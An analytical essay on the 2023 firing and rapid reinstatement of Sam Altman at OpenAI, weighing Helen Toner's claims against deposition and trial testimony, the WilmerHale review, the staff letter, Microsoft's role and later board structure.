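In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. It discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as an example of restraint and compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with it. Altman was furious, and according to Toner, he lied to other directors to try to "push me off the board" when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

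Press reports from late 2023, all based on anonymous sources, were more specific. They said Altman had led other directors to think that McCauley wanted Toner removed, when she did not. McCauley's opinion would have mattered because removing a director took four of the six votes. Altman could count on Brockman and perhaps Sutskever, so he needed one independent director to join them, and D'Angelo would have been easier to persuade if McCauley had seemed to agree.

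Sutskever's deposition confirms that Altman was discussing Toner's removal from the board, including with him. Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the article. At least once he supported the idea that Toner should leave, but within weeks he voted with her to fire Altman.

His testimony also makes Altman's anger look more reasonable than it does in Toner's version. A director who publicly praises a competitor at her own company's expense can expect some colleagues to want her to resign. But the testimony doesn't settle whether Altman lied about McCauley. Altman has said he disagrees significantly with Toner's recollection of events. The directors reportedly compared notes on what he had told each of them, but they have not published those notes.

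### Two executives and the memos

Toner said that two executives, whom she did not name, had told the board in autumn 2023 that they could not trust Altman. She said they used the phrase "psychological abuse", told the board he was not the right person to lead the company to AGI, and sent screenshots of him "lying and being manipulative in different situations". Mike Isaac (2024) had already reported in the New York Times in March that Murati approached the board with concerns in the weeks before the firing, and later testimony leaves little doubt that the other executive was Sutskever.

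Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her. According to Futurism, he was not open with her at first and suggested that she talk to Murati. After he spoke with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo on Altman. Its first page accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that he thought Altman should be fired.

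Other accounts, including The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman, give a figure of about seventy pages for the material Sutskever compiled, whereas the lawyers at his deposition were counting a single exhibit. He had also written a memo criticising Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not received by then. The larger figure most likely covers both memos. That would make the Brockman memo a little under twenty pages, though its actual length is not public.

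The memo's sources matter more than its length. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with him, asking what he had checked. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors". Murati had told him this, repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and he did not ask Brockman.

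He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety panel, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. His memo suggested that the directors might want to talk to two researchers, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether any of the directors did, and he never discussed it with them. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

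The Y Combinator story shows the risk in this. Toner repeated a version of it in her interview, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that the firm's founder, Paul Graham, called her description untrue. Graham says Altman had to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI and agreed at once to leave the firm. Whether that counts as being fired is debatable, but it is very different from being dismissed for creating chaos and setting colleagues against each other.

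Sutskever did not retract the memo. He said he had learned no facts that changed his view, only "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Some of the memo was based on his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had a personal grievance, since he believed Altman was pitting Pachocki against him. But Amodei had made the same complaint about Altman years earlier, and Murati made it in her own testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

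Murati's lawyer denied in 2024 that she had gone to the board to get Altman fired, and said that Altman already knew all of her criticisms. A document dated 30 September 2022 supports the second point. In it, Murati complained to Altman about "constant panic", priorities that kept changing, and hearing of his concerns from other people. She stood by these criticisms at the trial but called them "completely management related". Toner had said in the podcast that Murati and Sutskever had since tried to play down what they told the board, and she testified in 2026 that their concerns had materially advanced the directors' own. Only notes of Murati's conversations with the board could show whether the directors took her description of a difficult boss as a judgment that he was unfit to lead, or whether she softened her account once he was back.

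### Secrecy and haste

Toner's last claim was that the directors told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Sutskever's conduct fits this. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, through an expiring link, because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

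The need for secrecy could also excuse the lack of checking. If the directors had asked Kwon, Lightcap and half a dozen others about Altman's honesty, one of them might well have told him. But Sutskever, who called the process "rushed", blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters" rather than the need for secrecy. Without interviewing anybody, the independent directors could at least have looked up what the safety panel had approved. An outside lawyer could have checked more, although every extra week would have given Altman another chance to find out or to get Toner off the board.

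### OpenAI's and Altman's replies

Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, answered Toner in a statement that the podcast included. The Verge quotes him as "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He cited an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale and said that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. He did not deny any of her specific claims. The employees' support is weak evidence about those claims, because few of them could have known what Altman told the directors. Toner also attributed the support to fear, saying that people who had had terrible experiences with Altman were afraid of what he would do if he stayed in power, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*.

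The review deserves more weight. A committee of the new board hired WilmerHale in December 2023, and the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from worries about unsafe products, the speed of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but quickly and without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

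Toner could accept nearly all of this, though some readers took it as a vindication of Altman. Her complaint was that she could not rely on what Altman said about safety reviews, which is a loss of trust, and she had never said that an unsafe product was the reason for firing him. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, had "accurately recounted" the board's reasons. The finding that his conduct did not *mandate* removal leaves open whether it justified removal. OpenAI's summary does not settle whether Altman misled the directors, which is the question that matters most for Toner's account.

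A full report might answer the question. OODAloop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report, and noted that OpenAI released only a summary. OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings to the committee but no written report, so a full one may not exist. Zilis told the court that the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened worried her most. The people who decided what to publish had already taken Altman back and had an obvious interest in closing the matter.

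D'Angelo's later position counts against Toner's account. He had voted to fire Altman and was still a director in March 2024, when Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about the evidence, or he may have thought that OpenAI could not survive a second attempt to remove Altman.

Altman defended himself in court on 12 May 2026, when Musk was asking the judge to remove Altman from his job. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Molo pointed out that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had each said under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did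 not agree with it. California Insider quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and reports that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

This denies intent, but the directors could still have received wrong or incomplete information, as most of the specific incidents suggest. McCauley testified that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and a board can have such doubts about a chief executive who is careless as well as one who lies.

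### Which claims hold up

"Untested" here means that the public evidence comes from one side and that nobody has released the documents that could confirm or refute it.

| Toner's claim | Standing | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter | Corroborated | Whether Altman had been asked to give notice of launches |
| Altman owned the startup fund and did not tell the board | Ownership corroborated | Whether he stood to gain from it |
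| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety reviews | Untested, though Murati swore to a similar falsehood told to her | What the safety panel's records and the board's minutes say |
| Altman tried to remove Toner after her paper | Corroborated | How close he came to a fourth vote |
| He lied to other directors to do it | Disputed | What the directors' notes of those conversations contain |
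| Two executives gave the board evidence against Altman | Corroborated | How much of it was first-hand |
| Both executives thought he should not lead OpenAI | Corroborated for Sutskever, disputed for Murati | What Murati told the directors in private |
| The board kept its plan secret because it expected Altman to block it | Corroborated as the directors' belief | Whether a slower, open inquiry could have succeeded |

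## Why was the firing reversed within five days?

At about noon in California on Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The directors had told Murati the night before that she would be interim chief executive. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from *Musk v. Altman*, found that Murati phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, ten to fifteen minutes before Altman was told. By that night Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned.

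On Saturday the directors discussed taking Altman back and also spoke to Anthropic. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, with Nadella as mediator, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the staff letter on Monday 20 November. Altman and the directors agreed on a new board on Tuesday, and OpenAI announced his return late that night, already 22 November on the East Coast.

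### The tender offer and Microsoft's offer

Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive put the offer on hold after the firing, and the sale went ahead once Altman was back. Employees who had planned to sell could therefore expect their money if Altman returned, but had little idea when they would get it if he didn't.

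Nobody has shown how many employees were motivated mainly by the delayed share sale. Recent recruits had few shares to sell, and some of Altman's old colleagues would probably have backed him without a financial incentive. But the delay gave people who knew little about the dispute a reason to want it settled quickly and on Altman's terms.

Employees who quit would normally have given up their unvested shares, which they had not yet worked long enough to keep. Microsoft removed most of that cost. On Saturday evening its president, Brad Smith, reported that a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., was ready to be registered on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team, including their pay and unvested equity, at roughly $25 billion. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* describes a text in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief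 operating officer, priced the employees' equity at $25 billion without Sutskever's vested stake and $29 billion with it.

Nadella said in his deposition that the offer "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to join Microsoft's competitors. At the trial he denied demanding that the board take Altman back, according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. He didn't need to, because once Microsoft had offered to hire everybody, the directors could no longer assume that Altman's departure would put OpenAI's technology in more careful hands.

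In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls OpenAI's executives telling the directors at a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, a remark that became notorious. Sutskever thought that could be true in some extreme case but was "definitely" not true then.

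Her position made sense for a director whose duty was to humanity, not the company. A charity set up to make AGI safe might do better to close than to build it badly. But her argument depended on the work stopping, or at least slowing down, if OpenAI collapsed. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same research under Altman without a nonprofit board to supervise them. California Insider reports that Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us about what the best way to pursue" the mission was. The directors might have accepted the end of OpenAI, but they had no reason to prefer that Altman lead the research at Microsoft instead of at OpenAI.

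### The staff letter

The signatories threatened to resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary unless the board stepped down. The usual count is 745 of about 770 employees, or 97 percent. Field gives "more than 750". Signatures kept coming in during the day, which probably explains the difference.

So few employees held out that anyone who did not sign was conspicuous. Over the weekend, hundreds had already publicly posted hearts or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Toner thinks fear of Altman explains some of this support, but she was not in the office and had lost her board seat because of that support. The letter was not wholly spontaneous. Early on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it to the board. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep AGI out of his hands.

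Some of the signers would certainly have left. Brockman, Pachocki and others had resigned before Microsoft made any public offer, and dozens more announced that they were going when they heard about Shear. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign. Most of the others risked little by signing the letter on Monday, because they could decide later whether to leave, and it succeeded before anyone had to decide.

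But the directors could not wait to find out whether the signers were serious. A lab can survive losing most of its recruiters and salespeople, but not most of the few dozen people who know how to train its best model. The threat would work even if only a fifth of the signers meant it, as long as that fifth included most of those people. The signers also had other places to go. On Monday, Murati urged Nadella to make a public statement supporting the team so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

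### A board that would not explain itself

Employees faced a lost payout and the possible collapse of the company, and nobody had given them a specific reason for the firing. On Friday the board had said only that Altman was "not consistently candid". Management then told staff in a memo that the firing was not about "malfeasance", which must have made the firing seem even less necessary. On Sunday the directors added that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no example. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation, according to a later GeekWire article on the trial.

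The directors reportedly kept quiet on legal advice. They had reason to be cautious, since a detailed accusation could have brought a lawsuit and would have exposed Murati and Sutskever as their sources. Toner also told the Wall Street Journal that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, Fortune reported that December. Their silence gave the directors legal protection, but nobody had sued them, and it hurt them in the dispute at OpenAI, which they were losing.

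Murati could have spoken for the board. She had supplied much of the evidence, she ran the company's daily work and the staff trusted her. According to Toner's testimony, Murati told the board she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have made the decision legitimate. She said Murati had been waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that she could determine the outcome herself.

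Murati tried to rehire Altman. She told Nadella she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the board's Sunday statement. Hers was the first name on the staff letter, which listed her replacement by Shear among its complaints. Toner says Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing. The staff therefore judged the decision without knowing that one of their own leaders had helped bring it about.

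Murati's defence is that she had to deal with an emergency. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she testified OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Someone can consistently believe that a chief executive is dishonest and that his sudden removal will wreck the company. It's harder to defend her letting colleagues sign a protest against the board's process without telling them about her part in that process.

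Sutskever changed sides on Monday, apologised publicly and signed the letter. He had misjudged how the staff would react. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had expected them to cheer, but he testified under oath that he "had not expected them to cheer" and had not thought they would "feel strongly either way". Asked why he withdrew his support for the firing, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares, by Heath's account, so he stood to lose a fortune if that happened, although he testified that he was not worried about his equity.

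After Sutskever reversed his position, the three independent directors could still outvote him. But none of them worked at OpenAI, and the only director who did had now joined the revolt. Murati told Scott on Monday morning that they were "close to having the board resign" because "Ilya signed our petition."

### Shear and the call to Anthropic

The directors tried to hold out by finding a new chief executive. They reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI, who both declined. Shear accepted on Sunday night. He promised to investigate the firing and said he supported selling OpenAI's products, which might have reassured people who thought the board opposed commercialization. But he had no following at the company. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy", and his appointment led to resignations when the directors needed calm.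 By Tuesday he was helping to negotiate the new board.

The other attempt was a merger with Anthropic that would have put Dario Amodei in charge of the combined company. Everyone agrees that the talks were short, but the accounts conflict on nearly everything else.

| Account | Who approached whom | How keen the two sides were |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unnamed person with direct knowledge, 2023 | OpenAI's board approached Amodei | Amodei quickly declined to be chief executive |
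| Sutskever, under oath, 2025 | He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic made the first contact | Anthropic expressed "excitement" but raised practical obstacles; the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all |
| Toner, replying to Sutskever, 2025 | She did not bring about the call | She disagreed that the other directors supported a merger |

The Information reported in 2023, citing a source, that the directors raised a merger as part of an effort to recruit Amodei. Toner's denial, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, doesn't rule out contact by another director. She later testified that making Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. The board probably approached Anthropic first, since it needed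 a chief executive and Amodei already had a company. Sutskever is the only source for Anthropic's excitement, and he was "very unhappy" about the idea. But Anthropic's leaders could have liked the prospect and still seen that it was impractical.

Sutskever couldn't say what the obstacles were. One was probably Microsoft's veto over mergers, which had outraged Amodei in 2019. He would have needed Microsoft's consent to take over OpenAI, and Microsoft was trying to keep Altman.

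OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, suggested in the deposition that Toner was close to Anthropic. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever confirmed the marriage and was vague about the rest. Eddy was defending the company that had taken Altman back, and these connections don't show that Toner acted for Anthropic. But they made a merger a terrible idea politically. A director who had just published a paper praising Anthropic was considering handing OpenAI to it, and staff who already suspected the board's motives were unlikely to see this as a rescue.

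### The terms of Altman's return

Altman had insisted that every director who voted against him resign, and his allies wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing. He returned as chief executive on weaker terms. Neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

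Whether this was a compromise in practice depended on who the new directors were, and Altman discussed candidates with Microsoft by text while he was negotiating. When he asked whether Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, would be acceptable, Nadella said no and Scott added a "strong strong no". GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Nadella's views. The board did go against Microsoft in one case, appointing Summers even though Smith had called him "too risky". Still, Microsoft could object to a candidate before most of OpenAI's employees knew there was a list. When asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

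McCauley doubted Taylor's independence. She said in her deposition that Altman had proposed him for the board months earlier, when the directors were trying to expand it, and she recalled that Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict of interest. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, the new board gave Altman back his seat, so the directors' main structural gain, keeping him off the board, lasted less than four months.

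### Could a better-prepared board have held out?

Sutskever's criticism of the rushed process suggests that he blames the way the board handled the firing. Murati came close to agreeing in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that she still thinks OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement, but that in hindsight she would have pushed harder for information, transparency and a better transition plan. Nadella more bluntly called the firing "amateur city".

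Sutskever, Murati and Nadella all have an interest in blaming the firing's execution, because that would mean Sutskever was right about Altman, Murati was right to reverse the firing and Nadella was only dealing with the consequences. But the board did make mistakes. The directors gave Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, less than a day's notice and apparently never made sure that she would defend them. They had no permanent successor ready. They acted while a tender offer was pending, although waiting for it to close would have removed one of the staff's reasons to revolt. They also prepared no public case, even though they expected Altman to fight.

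Some of these mistakes would have been hard to avoid while keeping the plan from Altman. But Murati already knew about the plan on Thursday night, and the directors could have asked her then whether she would tell the staff on Friday what she had told the board. If she had refused, they would have learned before they fired him that the firing was likely to fail.

The opposing view is that no amount of preparation would have helped, because a board cannot keep a lab together when its researchers and funders are willing to leave. Toner and McCauley moved towards this view in May 2024, when they argued in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" had shown that such companies need outside regulation, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports. That conclusion also suits them, since it attributes their defeat to OpenAI's structure.

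Legal scholarship is of limited help in explaining the reversal. David Schizer's analysis for Musk's side concerns the directors' right to dismiss Altman. A court can enforce that right against a chief executive who refuses to step down, but it can't force several hundred engineers to keep working for the company.

The structural explanation is wrong to treat the wishes of staff and funders as fixed, because Nadella's depended on what the staff did. He feared a mass departure to competitors, and Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying "We wanted to hang on to the band." If the employees had stayed with Murati, he would have had little reason to spend $25 billion on moving them. So the outcome depended mostly on the employees, most of whom threatened to leave on the third day, after a weekend without an explanation and a second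 change of chief executive.

If the board had had Murati's support and shown the staff two or three documented incidents, it would probably still have lost Brockman, Pachocki and many others, but it might well have kept the company together. The structural explanation is right that even a well-run dismissal would have delayed the tender offer or lowered its value, and sent some of the best researchers to competitors. The directors had the votes to impose those losses on staff who had not agreed to them, but they needed the same staff to keep working.

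### What the directors can do now

Under the 2025 structure, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI. That is strong formal control for an owner of 26 percent. But the Foundation has eight directors, including Altman, and Courthouse News reports that all but one also sit on the company's board. If the company's directors failed to stand up to the chief executive, the Foundation's directors would mostly have to replace themselves. D'Angelo is the only remaining director who voted to fire Altman in 2023. Another such vote may also be harder to win because, according to Schizer's analysis, the simple-majority rule ended in October 2025.

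The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee. Under the terms OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. In 2023 the board's main recourse against a chief executive it didn't trust was to fire him. Kolter's committee can hold back a single model while leaving Altman in his job and the employees' shares in place, which would give the staff much less reason to revolt.
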